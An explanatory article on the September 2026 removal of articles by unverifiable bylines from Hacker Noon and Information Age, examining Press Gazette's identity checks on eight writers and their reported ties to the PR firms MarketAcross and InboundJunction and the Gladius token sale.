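# Tech websites' removal of articles by journalists who could not be verified (September 2026)

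## What happened in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Press Gazette, a British trade publication that covers the news industry, first reported that two technology websites, Hacker Noon and Information Age, had removed articles by writers whose existence nobody could confirm. The websites removed them after Press Gazette contacted them. Its reporter Rob Waugh had been looking into four names credited with many articles about cryptocurrency and technology. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) reported that Press Gazette had asked publications that ran the four writers' work to verify the writers' credentials, and that none had been able to.

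The four bylines, Sadie Ann Williamson, Ralph Tkatchuk, Victor G Snyder and Daan Pepijn, had appeared in Forbes, Entrepreneur, The Next Web and elsewhere. All four had sparse online profiles and few contact details. This makes them unverified, but does not prove that they were invented. Nobody has admitted to making any of them up, and the public relations firm that Press Gazette connected with several of them denies that its employees run the profiles.

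### From May to September

Four months before the September report, on 12 May 2026, *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities* (Waugh, 2026) raised the same doubts about four other writers: Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind. A tipster had pointed Press Gazette towards them. Together they had written more than 1,000 articles for more than 30 outlets, and none of the publications Press Gazette asked could verify the writers.

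Muck Rack, a directory that archives journalists' published work, lists 526 articles for Jackson, more than 500 for Aureliano, 238 for Kuznetsov and more than 100 for Liebkind. These totals are best treated as rough, because Waugh calls Kuznetsov the most prolific of the four. By the time anyone asked about the work, Liebkind's latest listed piece was six years old and Aureliano's was four. Jackson stopped writing for the finance site TheStreet in January 2025, and Kuznetsov's most recent article also dates from 2025.

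By 3 September, none of the four writers from May had come forward, and Waugh had added four more. The figure of 1,000 articles covers only the May writers. In its account of the September report, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) at one point applies that figure to the whole investigation, but it gives no total for the newer four. For Williamson and Snyder, it mentions only "dozens" of pieces.

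Later developments mostly concerned other people. On 10 September Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, a product that aims to keep publishers from running misleading AI-generated content, as Ponsford (2026) announced in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*. Later that month the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) explained that it had withdrawn an article because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. The contributor's byline is not one of the eight. Several Canadian websites took down work under the same name, according to Kestler-D'Amours (2026), in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*.

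### Which articles went

Four sites removed articles after hearing from Press Gazette. A fifth, the information technology site CIO, no longer carries an article by Tkatchuk, but the reason is unknown.

| Site | Articles removed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investopedia | All those by Joe Liebkind | By 13 May 2026, after Press Gazette made contact |
| Tech.eu | Those by Joe Liebkind | By 13 May 2026, after Press Gazette made contact |
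| Hacker Noon | Articles by writers among the September four | By 3 September 2026, after Press Gazette made contact |
| Information Age | Articles by writers among the September four | By 3 September 2026, after Press Gazette made contact |
| CIO | One by Ralph Tkatchuk, promoting a crypto token | Unknown |

Press Gazette's report, last updated on 13 May, already lists the removals at Investopedia and Tech.eu, so the reporter's questions probably prompted them, rather than public reaction to the story. PPC Land describes the CIO article as "now-removed" but gives no date or reason, though a copy survives in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. CIO may have removed it years ago during routine cleanup, so the removal shouldn't be counted as a response to Press Gazette.

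It is also unclear whose articles the sites removed in September, or how many. Waugh writes only that the two sites removed "articles by the journalists". Of the four writers, PPC Land names only Williamson as having been published on either site, and it names her on both, so her articles are the most likely to have been removed. Hacker Noon had also published Jackson, one of the four writers in the May report, but that report doesn't mention any removals by Hacker Noon.

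The sites have said little about why they removed the articles. Investopedia did not respond when Press Gazette asked for comment. PPC Land quotes the public relations firm's managing partner at length but nobody from Hacker Noon or Information Age. On 3 September, some of the publications that had featured Snyder were still looking into his profile, but none had been able to verify him or put Press Gazette in touch with him.

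### How an outside writer gets published

The eight writers were contributors, meaning outside writers, paid or unpaid, whose articles a site publishes. A contributor does not have to visit the office or speak to anyone there, so a publication can run someone's work and later be unable to say whether that person exists.

To submit a story to Hacker Noon (also written HackerNoon), a newcomer signs up with an email address and password, or with a Google account, and chooses a handle. HackerNoon's *Hacking Hacker Noon* points out that there is no application. The writer then uploads the story, adds tags and a picture, and confirms that they have the right to submit it and have disclosed any vested interests involving the companies it mentions. HackerNoon tells contributors that a staff editor should review the story within about three business days.

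The editor reviews the text. HackerNoon's *Top questions* lists ten common reasons for rejecting a story, including missing sources, plagiarism, poor grammar and too much promotion, but not doubt about who the writer is. Such doubt could hardly be grounds for automatic rejection, because the site welcomes pseudonyms used by real people who write the work themselves.

HackerNoon's *Second Human Rule* also requires someone other than the author to read every article before publication, unless the author has a "verified writer" account. HackerNoon's *Verified Writers* uses the term for long-standing contributors and graduates of the company's writing programmes, who have earned the editors' trust and may publish directly. It doesn't mean that anyone has checked the writer's identity. HackerNoon has also announced an arrangement for GPTZero, which makes an AI detector (software that estimates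 how likely it is that AI produced a text or picture), to analyse its articles sentence by sentence. The detector might catch a machine-written article, but it can't establish whether the named author is a real person.

Individuals publish on Hacker Noon for free, while a business pays a fee to appear as the author with its logo on the page. A company that wants to save the money or avoid being named therefore has some reason to submit under a person's name, though this incentive is not evidence about any particular byline.

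The British site Information Age (not the Australian magazine of the same name) works more like a traditional publication. Would-be contributors email an editor their name, credentials, idea and links to earlier writing. The site does not accept promotional posts and asks contributors to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Its published guidance does not include an identity check. Individual editors may have made their own checks, but under the published procedure the contributor supplies all the evidence.

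Once one site has published a piece, the writer can send the link to other sites. An editor reassured by a string of respectable bylines may be relying on checks that no earlier editor made, so a single name can spread across many publications. In August 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported on a freelance called "Margaux Blanchard", whose work had appeared in Wired, Business Insider, a magazine run by the free-expression group Index on Censorship, and on several other sites. Press Gazette has since described Blanchard as an invention.

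In the May report, a website editor told Waugh anonymously that they had regularly exchanged emails with Jackson but had never got him onto a video call. The editor found him "mysterious" and wondered whether he had a job with a company that did not allow him to freelance. This was a reasonable guess, since people do write on the side without telling their employers, and an editor with a usable article has little reason to ask further. In October 2026, *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026) described a journalism team still debating whether it needed stricter checks on the identity of the people it commissioned.

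Much of the writing in question dates from a period when coverage of crypto projects was especially valuable. One crypto journalist told Press Gazette that the May four appeared during the boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs) between 2016 and 2019. In an ICO, a project raises money by selling new crypto tokens to the public, so it needs potential buyers to hear about the token. Contributor sections let outsiders reach those buyers. The Next Web, which published Pepijn, had a contributor platform by November 2017, when one of its editors wrote a guide to it (Maack (2017), in *Everything you need to know about the TNW contributor platform*).

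Public relations firms use the term "earned media" for favourable press coverage of a client that is obtained without buying advertising space. Its value depends on readers taking it for an independent judgement, so it matters who wrote it. The trade's vocabulary can be confusing. For example, *How to prepare bylines for publication on our sites* (2022), from the technology news publisher TechDay, offers organisations paid options for submitting "bylines", by which it means whole guest posts or opinion columns.

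### Four questions that the coverage merges

Reports about the eight writers often treat several different accusations as one. The business-journalism site Talking Biz News covered the September story in *Tech publications removing content from fake authors* (Roush, 2026). Its headline calls the authors "fake", but the article refers only to authors whose identities the publications could not confirm. The technology site Futurism had gone further in May with *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That headline uses the word "accused", but it combines four claims: that the writers don't exist ("fake"), that AI was involved ("AI-generated"), that someone else is behind the work ("puppets"), and that the articles are covert advertising ("shill crypto"). Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs different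 evidence.

An employer can check whether a writer's name and biography belong to a real person by looking for a personnel record or asking the writer to join a video call. A writer's failure to reply is suspicious but doesn't prove that the person is invented, particularly if their last article came out six years ago and their email address may no longer work.

Whether the named journalists exist is a separate question from who or what wrote the articles. "Reuben Jackson" could be a pseudonym for a real author who answered the editor's emails, and a real person with a real career can put their name to an article that an agency drafted. Settling authorship would take drafts, payment records or an account from whoever submitted the articles. Secrecy about names is also less telling in crypto than it would be in, say, medical reporting. Jasper Hamill, a former technology editor at The Sun and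 Metro, reminded Press Gazette that nobody knows the true identity of Satoshi Nakamoto, the founder of Bitcoin, but he also regards a missing history as one of the clearest warning signs of a fake crypto promoter.

Whether the portraits were AI-generated is a separate question from whether the articles were. A human-written article can carry a computer-made portrait, and a real person who dislikes being photographed might well use one. Pepijn wrote in support of a crypto token in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, so present-day writing tools cannot explain that article. PPC Land sensibly treats the affair as a failure to verify identity, not as a case of AI-generated text.

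Finally, an article is undisclosed promotion if someone with an interest in the token paid for or arranged it and readers were not told. Jackson's articles on the finance site Benzinga carry the tag "Market Across", the name of a public relations firm, which suggested to Waugh that they were promotional or sponsored. If they were, the tag at least partly disclosed it. The tag is not evidence about whether Jackson exists, because real journalists can also be paid for praise.

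The removals don't settle these questions, because an editor may take an article down out of caution, without learning anything new about its author. Hacker Noon's case is especially hard to interpret. The site accepts pseudonyms, so a byline that couldn't be matched to a legal name would not by itself break its published rules, but hiding a vested interest would. Its editors may have suspected a hidden interest, or may have decided that articles by a writer nobody could reach weren't worth the trouble. Little can be concluded from the articles that stayed online elsewhere, either. Press Gazette also questioned other publications, and none could vouch for the writers.

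## Checks on whether the eight writers exist

Publications can check claims made by contributors they have never met, because writers' biographies often name employers, universities, companies or clubs, which tend to keep records. Press Gazette asked the organisations concerned about a few of these claims. Otherwise it relied on messages to the writers, traces they had left online and the publications that had run their work.

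The value of a check depends on how often a real person would fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 in 20 invented writers would not answer a reporter's message, and that 12 in 20 real freelancers who stopped writing years ago wouldn't either. Silence would then multiply the odds that a writer is invented by only 19/12, or about 1.6. Now suppose that a large employer would miss a real former employee in one of every 20 searches. If it found no record of the writer, the odds that the job claim is false would rise about twentyfold. But someone who never worked there may still exist.

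### Sadie Ann Williamson

More claims have been tested in Williamson's biography than in any of the others, and hers are the only ones that an outside organisation is known to have contradicted. Information Age introduced her as the founder of Williamson Fintech Consulting, with more than a decade in financial technology and a leadership programme for small business owners due in late 2018. Growth Business, a British business site, had almost the same text without the date. *Sadie Williamson*, her author page at Bitcoin Magazine, describes her as a "proud resident" of Auckland. These pages do not corroborate each other, because contributors usually send the same biography to every site.

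Her LinkedIn page, according to PPC Land, listed work for the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte in both Sydney and Auckland, and years of coaching at Ponsonby Rugby Club in Auckland. Deloitte's press office told Press Gazette that it had no record that anyone of that name had ever worked there. The rugby club had no record of her either.

Deloitte's answer is the strongest result from any of the identity checks, because a large firm keeps payroll records and the claim was specific enough to check. The firm could still have missed her. A press office looks for the name a reporter supplies. Sadie began as a pet form of Sarah, so a search for Sadie might miss an employee recorded as Sarah Williamson. It also wouldn't find a woman who worked there under an earlier surname. PPC Land doesn't mention whether Press Gazette asked about other names, or whether the press office searched both countries'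 records.

The club's answer is weaker evidence, because amateur clubs depend on volunteers and may keep poor lists of them, although somebody would probably remember a coach who had been there for years. Still, an accounting firm and a rugby club are unlikely to lose track of the same person by coincidence. The main innocent explanation for both answers would be a change of name.

The other checks on Williamson are much weaker. Waugh found that her consultancy's Quay Street address is in a retail area and that Google Maps lists no company of that name. But a consultant may work from home and rent a postal address above a shop, and a one-person business doesn't need a map listing. New Zealand's public Companies Register would be a better check because it lists the directors of registered companies. Finding no entry there would still be inconclusive, since a sole trader doesn't have to register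 a company. PPC Land's account mentions the map but not the register.

Nobody at the consultancy answered Press Gazette's repeated messages. Their silence is slightly more significant than it would be for someone who stopped writing in 2017, because one of Williamson's Bitcoin Magazine articles looks back on China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin activity.

Williamson's interviewees might also remember her. Growth Business lists a question-and-answer article under her byline with Janne Juhala, the chief executive of Logmore, about innovations in logistics monitoring. If Juhala spoke to her by phone or video, at least a person asked the questions. If the questions came by email through a publicist, Juhala may know no more about her than the editors do. PPC Land doesn't mention any attempt to ask her interviewees.

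### Ralph Tkatchuk, Victor G Snyder and Daan Pepijn

Tkatchuk's claimed degrees should be easy to check because universities keep graduate records for decades, but PPC Land reports no inquiry to the University of Calgary. Practical Ecommerce's author page, *Ralph Tkatchuk*, says he has bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from the university. It also describes him as the founder of TK DataSec, a fraud-prevention and security consultancy, and as an adviser since 2001 to health care companies, banks and management consultants. It doesn't name these clients, so they can't be asked to confirm his work. Built In's *Ralph Tkatchuk* also lists the university and the consultancy.

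Press Gazette sent him several messages through LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) and got no answer. Both accounts were active, though Press Gazette thought his profile looked automated. His silence is somewhat more suspicious than most, because a message is more likely to reach someone through an active account than an abandoned one. Automation alone is less suspicious, since many consultants use software that posts links on a schedule, and it can keep posting long after they stop logging in.

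Snyder presented himself as a business coach. Newsweek's *Victor Snyder*, a member profile on the magazine's forum, describes him as a Florida native living in Fort Lauderdale who had coached since 2003 and founded BossMakers in 2014. He joined the forum in April 2022, and his profile lists six articles. Entrepreneur's *Victor G. Snyder*, a page on that magazine's Spanish-language site, has nearly the same biography.

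Press Gazette found little sign of the business. According to PPC Land, Boss Makers had nine followers on X after a reported ten years of operation, and its website had gone offline. That is a small following for a coach who wrote for Newsweek about influence and the creator economy, though coaches can also get clients through referrals. Snyder did not answer emails sent through the Boss Makers site, but they may not have been delivered if the mailbox closed along with the site.

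Snyder's LinkedIn profile has also disappeared. PPC Land doesn't give the date of the deletion. If the profile vanished just after a reporter wrote to it, that would suggest somebody was reading the messages. Snyder was active fairly recently. One of his Newsweek articles advises businesses on getting through 2023, and Entrepreneur lists another on why the "Great Resignation", the wave of people leaving their jobs after the pandemic, was not over.

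The X accounts of Tkatchuk and Snyder appear to be based in Israel, not the United States. PPC Land doesn't explain how Press Gazette determined this. Press Gazette may have relied on the country X displays for an account, which can be misleading if the user is travelling or uses a virtual private network to disguise their location. A Florida native could also move abroad or hire someone there to run an account. The location is better evidence of who might be connected with the profiles than of whether Snyder exists.

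There is even less evidence about Pepijn, a freelance technology writer who has been inactive for some time. His LinkedIn account is also based in Israel, and he had not replied four weeks after Press Gazette asked him to verify his identity. PPC Land's account of him includes no employer, degree or company that anyone could check. He may be invented, but a real person who wrote about technology in 2017 and then moved on to other work could easily look the same.

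### The four writers from May

Waugh reported that all four of the May writers had ignored repeated requests to verify their identities. None of them advertised a way to contact them about commissions, which is odd for freelancers who depend on that work, but less so for people with another source of income, such as an ordinary job or a company that wants the coverage.

| Writer | Some of the outlets | Latest known article | Occupation claimed |
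|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Kuznetsov | Forbes, HuffPost, Cointelegraph, Investing.com | 2025 | Financial analyst and trader in Tel Aviv |
| Reuben Jackson | TheStreet, VentureBeat, Big Think, Crunchbase | January 2025 or soon after | Managing consultant in New York |
| Luis Aureliano | Investing.com, Benzinga, ADVFN, Born2Invest | About 2022 | Business writer and financial analyst |
| Joe Liebkind | Investopedia, Tech in Asia, Jerusalem Post, VentureBeat | About 2020 | Freelance technology journalist in Berlin |

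Kuznetsov's first known article dates from 2015, so the byline was in use for about ten years. He did not reply to messages on LinkedIn or at the email address he had supplied. His LinkedIn page describes him as a professional trader but lists only freelance writing, for five outlets. The two are compatible because a person who trades their own money has no employer to list.

The Next Web's *All Articles By Nikolai Kuznetsov* includes a more promising detail, that he is a black belt in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Instructors usually award that belt after many years of training, and practitioners tend to know who trained with whom, so calling a few clubs around Tel Aviv might turn up someone who knows him. Waugh mentions the belt because a co-founder of a public relations firm shares the hobby, but does not mention asking any clubs.

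Jackson wrote more than 50 articles for TheStreet alone. His LinkedIn page describes a consultant who helps organisations redesign themselves, while Bitcoin Magazine's *Reuben Jackson* describes a blockchain security expert and freelance writer. Both could describe the same person, since freelancers adjust their biographies to suit the publication, but neither names a firm that could confirm it. By May 2026 his LinkedIn account had been inactive for four years. He had stopped using it well before he stopped writing, so a message sent there might have gone unread even if he is real.

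The anonymous editor who exchanged emails with Jackson is the only person reported to have dealt directly with any of the eight. The emails suggest that someone was using the byline and answering questions about the work, but they can't show who. Waugh doesn't say how often the editor proposed a video call or what reasons Jackson gave for avoiding one. A writer hiding a second job from an employer would have reason to stay off camera, and so would someone at an agency using a made-up name. A real Reuben Jackson with nothing to hide would have had less reason, though some people dislike video calls.

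Aureliano and Liebkind gave almost no details that could be checked. Aureliano's biography on Investing.com mentions a dream of becoming a reporter at the Financial Times, which no employer can confirm. Liebkind was supposedly based in Berlin, where many freelance journalists work. Someone inventing a writer would have reason to avoid checkable claims, but many real freelancers also have one-line biographies.

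The better argument against the May four being real is that no publication has vouched for any of them. Someone who writes hundreds of articles normally deals with editors and interviewees, sends invoices, and perhaps goes to conferences. Harrison Dupré also points out that none of the four had a clear online history beyond their financial writing.

The strength of this argument depends on what the publications did when Press Gazette asked. A site that paid a writer in 2024 should be able to trace the payment, but one that ran free guest posts in 2017 may no longer have the emails or the editor who handled them. TheStreet, which published Jackson's most recent substantial body of work, did not respond to Press Gazette, so it may have searched and found nothing, or it may not have looked.

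### Reasoning from failed checks to non-existence

The coverage describes the writers' lack of replies in several ways. Waugh's May report says the writers ignored requests, and its subheading says they declined to provide evidence that they are real. The September report calls the newer four "unable to verify their identities". "Declined" implies that the requests reached the writers, and "unable" suggests that somebody tried, but a lack of replies doesn't show either. Harrison Dupré goes further, writing that it "very much looks like" crypto marketers have been operating made-up journalists. That may be right, but the identity checks on the May four can't establish it.

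The tipster behind the May report presumably picked those four names because something already looked wrong with them. A reporter investigating fake writers will then publish the names that fail the checks and drop the ones that pass. Neither the May report nor PPC Land's account of the September one mentions how many other writers Waugh looked into and cleared. On the illustrative figures above, a reporter who wrote to 50 real but long-inactive freelances would hear nothing from 30 of them. Eight writers failing to reply is therefore less remarkable than it seems, unless other evidence distinguishes them from real freelances who don't reply.

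An article's removal is also an unreliable guide to whether its writer exists. Roush (2025), in *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines*, reported that Scott Nover and Aaron Schaffer looked into the bylines on commentary articles Business Insider had withdrawn and found that one of the writers had books on sale and was mentioned in a Wikipedia article.

The silence after publication is stronger evidence that the May writers don't exist than an unanswered email is. By September, the four had had more than three months to object to public doubts about their existence, and a friend or former editor could have objected for them. A real person who had left journalism might not have noticed or cared, but that is less likely to be true of all four, especially as two were still publishing in 2025. However, a real person with something to hide would also have kept quiet.

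### How the rival explanations fit

An invented writer operated by other people would produce all of these results. No employer would have a record of the writer, nobody would appear on camera, and the operators would abandon the name when it stopped being useful. This explanation fits Williamson best, because Deloitte and the rugby club both contradicted her biography. It does not identify the operators. The public relations firm's denial covers only its own employees, so somebody else could have invented the writers even if the denial is true.

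Williamson could also be a real consultant in Auckland with a padded biography. A false spell at Deloitte would help somebody who sells advice to financial technology firms. A false claim to coach at the rugby club is harder to explain, because it would bring in little business and anybody in Auckland with a friend at the club could expose it. Someone inventing a New Zealander from abroad might have added the club for local colour without worrying about that. This is only a guess about motives, but it makes invention slightly the more likely explanation. A company record or a client who had met Williamson would outweigh it.

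Nobody seems to have tested the serious possibility that Snyder and Tkatchuk are real people who exaggerated their credentials. A coach with a few clients may describe a side business as an established firm, and Boss Makers' nine followers fit that explanation about as well as they fit an invented coach. Tkatchuk's degrees could be real and his list of banks and health care companies inflated.

Pepijn, Aureliano and Liebkind could be real people who ignore reporters or never saw the messages. That explanation is weaker for Kuznetsov and Jackson, who published more recently, and it works for Williamson only if both organisations failed to find a genuine record. The evidence against Williamson should not count against Pepijn just because the same article named them both. It would count against both if records showed that the same people ran the two bylines, but those records would have to come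 from outside the identity checks.

### The case for pseudonyms

Some or all of the eight may be real people writing under false names, which would be unusually easy to defend in crypto. People judged Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper on Bitcoin without knowing who had written it. Nakamoto's profile on an internet forum is also a precedent for pairing a false name with a doubtful biography, since it gave Japan as a home and many people doubt that Nakamoto lived there.

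Writers can also have practical reasons for secrecy. Criminals can rob or threaten a person they know to own cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Writers who recommended tokens during the ICO boom also risked hearing from angry investors or regulators when projects collapsed. Others may have had employers who banned outside work, as Jackson's editor suspected.

On this view, one would expect the checks to fail. Deloitte would have no record of a "Sadie Ann Williamson" if a former employee had made up that name for her articles. A writer protecting their identity would avoid video calls, and would be unwise to answer a reporter whose whole purpose was to identify them. After several years away from the subject, they would also gain little by coming forward.

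A pseudonym would explain a missing name, but it is a poor explanation for a detailed career. A pseudonymous writer can leave the biography blank or say that the name is false, which Hacker Noon would have allowed. Williamson's profile instead cited Deloitte and a consultancy as credentials. If a former Deloitte employee was using the name, the claim was true in substance, but naming the employer and two cities would have been careless for someone trying to hide their identity. If nobody behind the byline had worked there, readers were misled about her expertise as well as her name, and she would count as an invented writer even if one real person wrote every word.

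A pseudonymous writer can also prove they exist without telling the public who they are. They could reply from the email address they used to submit articles, or show identification to one editor in confidence. Jackson could easily have done this, because an editor who was curious about him was already writing to him. Even Jasper Hamill, who accepts that pseudonyms are part of crypto culture, counts a lack of genuine on-camera appearances as a possible warning sign.

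The explanation fits some of the eight better than others. Jackson and Kuznetsov wrote constantly about crypto, so the usual reasons for secrecy could apply to them. Snyder mostly gave management advice, and Tkatchuk offered help with fraud prevention. Both, like Williamson, advertised a business under their bylines. Consultants normally write such articles to attract clients, and a false name becomes a problem once a client wants to meet or sign a contract.

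### Documents that could settle each case

The most useful document would link a living person to both the name and the articles. A passport alone would not be enough, because many people share names and someone could use a real person's identity. Payment records are better if the publication paid the writer. American publishers normally ask US-based freelancers for a W-9 tax form, which gives a legal name and taxpayer number. If TheStreet paid Jackson directly, that form could show whether the name was real, a pseudonym, or a cover for a company.

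| Writer | Document most likely to settle the case | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Sadie Ann Williamson | A Deloitte employment record, under this or an earlier name | Deloitte, or Williamson herself |
| Ralph Tkatchuk | A record of the two computer science degrees | The University of Calgary |
| Victor G Snyder | A business registration for Boss Makers that names its owner | The state of Florida |
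| Daan Pepijn | A contributor agreement or payment record | The Next Web |
| Nikolai Kuznetsov | A payment record for one of the 2025 articles | The publication that ran it |
| Reuben Jackson | A W-9 form or bank details | TheStreet |
| Luis Aureliano | An invoice or payment record | Investing.com or Benzinga |
| Joe Liebkind | A contributor agreement or payment record | Investopedia |

Some of these records may not exist, and others may be private. Calgary might want the graduate's permission before confirming a degree. A publisher can't give a freelancer's tax form to a reporter, but it could check the form and say whether it had paid someone of that name. Snyder may be the easiest to check without help, because Florida generally requires people who trade under a business name to register it, and the public can search the register. For Williamson and Tkatchuk, an employment or degree record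 would still have to be linked to the articles, for example by a reply from the email address used to submit them.

Proof that a writer was invented would have to come from whoever operated the byline. An email in which someone assigned a colleague an article and told them to submit it as "Joe Liebkind" would be far more conclusive than hearing nothing from Liebkind for another year.

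## Links between the writers and cryptocurrency promotion

Public commercial records connect seven of the eight writers, all but Snyder, to clients of two related Israeli public relations firms, MarketAcross and InboundJunction. Some of these connections are much stronger than others. The emails and invoices that could show who was behind the eight bylines are private.

### The two firms

MarketAcross represents blockchain companies, while InboundJunction works mainly for other technology businesses. According to Itai Elizur's speaker biography for Paris Blockchain Week, MarketAcross is the blockchain branch of the InboundJunction group and has served more than 300 companies. Elizur is the managing partner of MarketAcross and a partner in InboundJunction. Waugh found that the two firms have the same founders and staff.

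Both firms charge for results. InboundJunction guarantees its clients "media hits" every month, meaning articles that feature or mention them, on its sales page *Visibility in all the right places*. MarketAcross says in *PR for the world's leading blockchain companies* that clients pay for media coverage, not for "representation".

A publicist on a monthly retainer gets paid even if every editor says no, but a firm that guarantees coverage needs outlets it can count on. A friendly contributor with access to several sites would be valuable to such a firm, though it could also keep its promise legitimately. Elizur is also a partner in Chainwire, which distributes cryptocurrency press releases, and many websites openly sell space for sponsored articles. The guarantee explains why a firm might want writers like these, but it is not evidence that either firm invented any.

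### What connects each writer to the firms

| Writer | Clients or coins covered | Other reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Kuznetsov | OPUS, NEO, QTUM and others | An old website gave InboundJunction's address |
| Reuben Jackson | TRON, Polkadot, Tezos | Benzinga articles carry the tag "Market Across" |
| Luis Aureliano | Gladius and others | Many sponsored posts on Benzinga, sponsor not named |
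| Joe Liebkind | Gladius, QTUM, TRON, EOS, Tatau, RSK, eToro, DAOstack | None |
| Sadie Ann Williamson | Akeyless | InboundJunction cited an article as earned media |
| Ralph Tkatchuk | Memcyco, Gladius | InboundJunction cited coverage as earned media; X account apparently based in Israel |
| Daan Pepijn | Gladius | LinkedIn account based in Israel |
| Victor G Snyder | None named | X account apparently based in Israel |

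The strongest evidence of a link is Kuznetsov's address. Waugh found an archived copy of his former website that placed him at the same street address as InboundJunction in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. It seems more likely that he worked for the firm at some point, or that somebody there set up the site, than that a writer who kept praising its clients shared its address by chance. However, other businesses may use the building, and a freelancer could have rented a desk there. Old registration records for the domain might show who paid for it.

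Kuznetsov's last known article, from 2025, promoted Paris Blockchain Week, and MarketAcross was the event's media partner. This is weaker evidence of a link, because big conferences attract a lot of coverage. Kuznetsov and Elad Mor, a co-founder of MarketAcross, also have Brazilian jiu-jitsu in common, but that is even weaker evidence.

Benzinga's labels are the closest thing to a record of payment. Waugh reports that many of Aureliano's 500 or so articles are sponsored posts on the site, so somebody presumably paid for them, but the labels don't show who. Jackson's articles are tagged with MarketAcross's name. This could mean that MarketAcross bought the space, that it uploaded the articles through its own account, or that it sent them to Benzinga's staff, who filed them under its name. Press Gazette asked Benzinga to confirm the relationship. Benzinga's billing records would probably show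 who paid, at least for the sponsored posts.

The overlap between the writers' subjects and the firms' clients is weaker evidence of a connection than it may seem. MarketAcross lists Binance, Solana, Cardano, Polkadot and Tron among its clients, and anyone who wrote hundreds of articles about cryptocurrency would have mentioned several of them. If one in ten cryptocurrency articles concerned a client, a writer with no connection to the firm who wrote 500 of them would have covered clients in about 50.

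Several dozen of Liebkind's articles appeared to promote clients, and Muck Rack lists only a little over 100 articles by him. Waugh doesn't compare his record with those of crypto reporters whom editors have met and who wrote for the same sites in the same years, which would be the fair comparison. Articles about small projects such as Tatau are stronger evidence of promotion than articles about famous ones, since fewer writers would have come across the small projects independently.

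A company on MarketAcross's current client list may have hired the firm long after an article appeared. For example, the firm's website has a testimonial from the EOS Network Foundation, which was founded in 2021, after Liebkind's last listed piece. Someone else connected with EOS may have hired the firm earlier, but the testimonial isn't evidence of that.

### The Akeyless and Memcyco case studies

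InboundJunction's own publicity connects Williamson and Tkatchuk to the company. The two clients concerned are security-software companies, so the question of promotion is not limited to cryptocurrency.

Akeyless sells software for managing the passwords, keys and other credentials that computer programs use to reach one another. InboundJunction's case study *Getting super technical, in the cloud* reports 117 media hits and three million impressions from a year's work for Akeyless, and describes the hits as earned media. PPC Land reports that InboundJunction gave Williamson's piece in Information Age as an example. This appears to be the article Waugh links to about managing encryption keys across several cloud providers, a subject very close to what Akeyless sells.

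The 117 articles counted in the case study came from the whole campaign, in which InboundJunction sought articles and passing mentions of the product across trade blogs and business technology sites. At one point PPC Land treats all 117 as coverage generated through Williamson's byline, which the case study doesn't support. Williamson may have written only one of them.

InboundJunction's *From seed founding announcement to multi-vertical Go-to-Market* reports 110 hits and 1.1 million impressions for Memcyco, which sells protection against websites that impersonate a company. InboundJunction looked for news stories on which Memcyco could comment and for coverage aimed at banks, online retailers and blockchain companies. According to PPC Land, the firm cited Tkatchuk's coverage as earned media for Memcyco. A security consultant who wrote about fraud would have been an obvious person to approach.

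In its case studies, InboundJunction took credit for the articles. It could have done so honestly if it had emailed a good idea to an independent writer, but the case studies would look the same if it had drafted the articles and found someone to put their name to them. Showing off a writer it knew to be invented would have been rash, because a prospective client might try to contact her, though before 2026 the firm would have had little reason to expect anyone to check.

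### Gladius

Four of the eight writers promoted the same small company, Gladius Network. Liebkind wrote about it for Investopedia and Tech in Asia, Tkatchuk for CIO, and Aureliano and Pepijn in one known article each. Gladius is the best case for studying the firms' role because court and regulatory records exist.

Max Niebylski co-founded Gladius in Washington DC in 2017, at age 18. The company wanted to protect websites from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker uses many computers to flood a site with requests until it stops working. As VentureBeat's *Gladius young leaders aim to stop denial of service attacks* explains, people and companies would rent out their unused internet capacity, and a website under attack could use that capacity to spread out the flood. Websites would pay for it in a new crypto token, GLA.

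Gladius sold the tokens between October and December 2017 and raised about $12.7 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. According to the law firm O'Melveny, there were about 1,700 buyers, who therefore spent an average of roughly $7,500 each. VentureBeat reports proceeds of $20 million, possibly because that figure is based on a later, higher ether price.

The evidence of the firms' involvement comes mainly from a lawsuit. In July 2018 Gladius Network (2018) told a federal court in Washington that its lawyers had introduced it to Nadav Dakner, the chief executive of InboundJunction, and that in September 2017 it had hired him "to facilitate investor interest in its business". It said that on 6 November Dakner introduced it to Krypton, which invested in blockchain start-ups. *Crypto Caselaw Minute (Week of 10.28.18)* (Palley and Rosario, 2018) lists Krypton as the defendant.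 These are the plaintiff's allegations, not court findings, though Gladius had no obvious reason to invent the hiring.

Waugh's May report attributes the work to MarketAcross, whereas the complaint names Dakner and InboundJunction, a small difference because the firms are closely related. It matters more whether "investor interest" meant introductions to wealthy investors, articles for the public, or both. The complaint describes one such introduction in its account of Krypton. PPC Land reports that Press Gazette identified Dakner as an investor in Gladius and as its marketing and public relations partner. If so, Dakner stood to gain from favourable coverage as well as from fees.

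Gladius was still testing its service in 2018, with about 1,000 participants in 80 countries by the time of VentureBeat's article. That summer it reported itself to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for having sold tokens without registering them. Both of Press Gazette's reports wrongly say that the company collapsed in 2017, and PPC Land's timeline puts the failure on 28 June 2017, months before the token sale began.

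The SEC (2019) announced a settlement with Gladius on 20 February 2019. The charge was failure to register the tokens, not fraud, and Gladius neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC imposed no fine because Gladius had come forward and agreed to register the tokens and return money to buyers who asked for it. The company ran out of money and closed that November, according to The Next Web's *Crypto firm that raised $12.7M with ICO admits it ran out of money* (2019).

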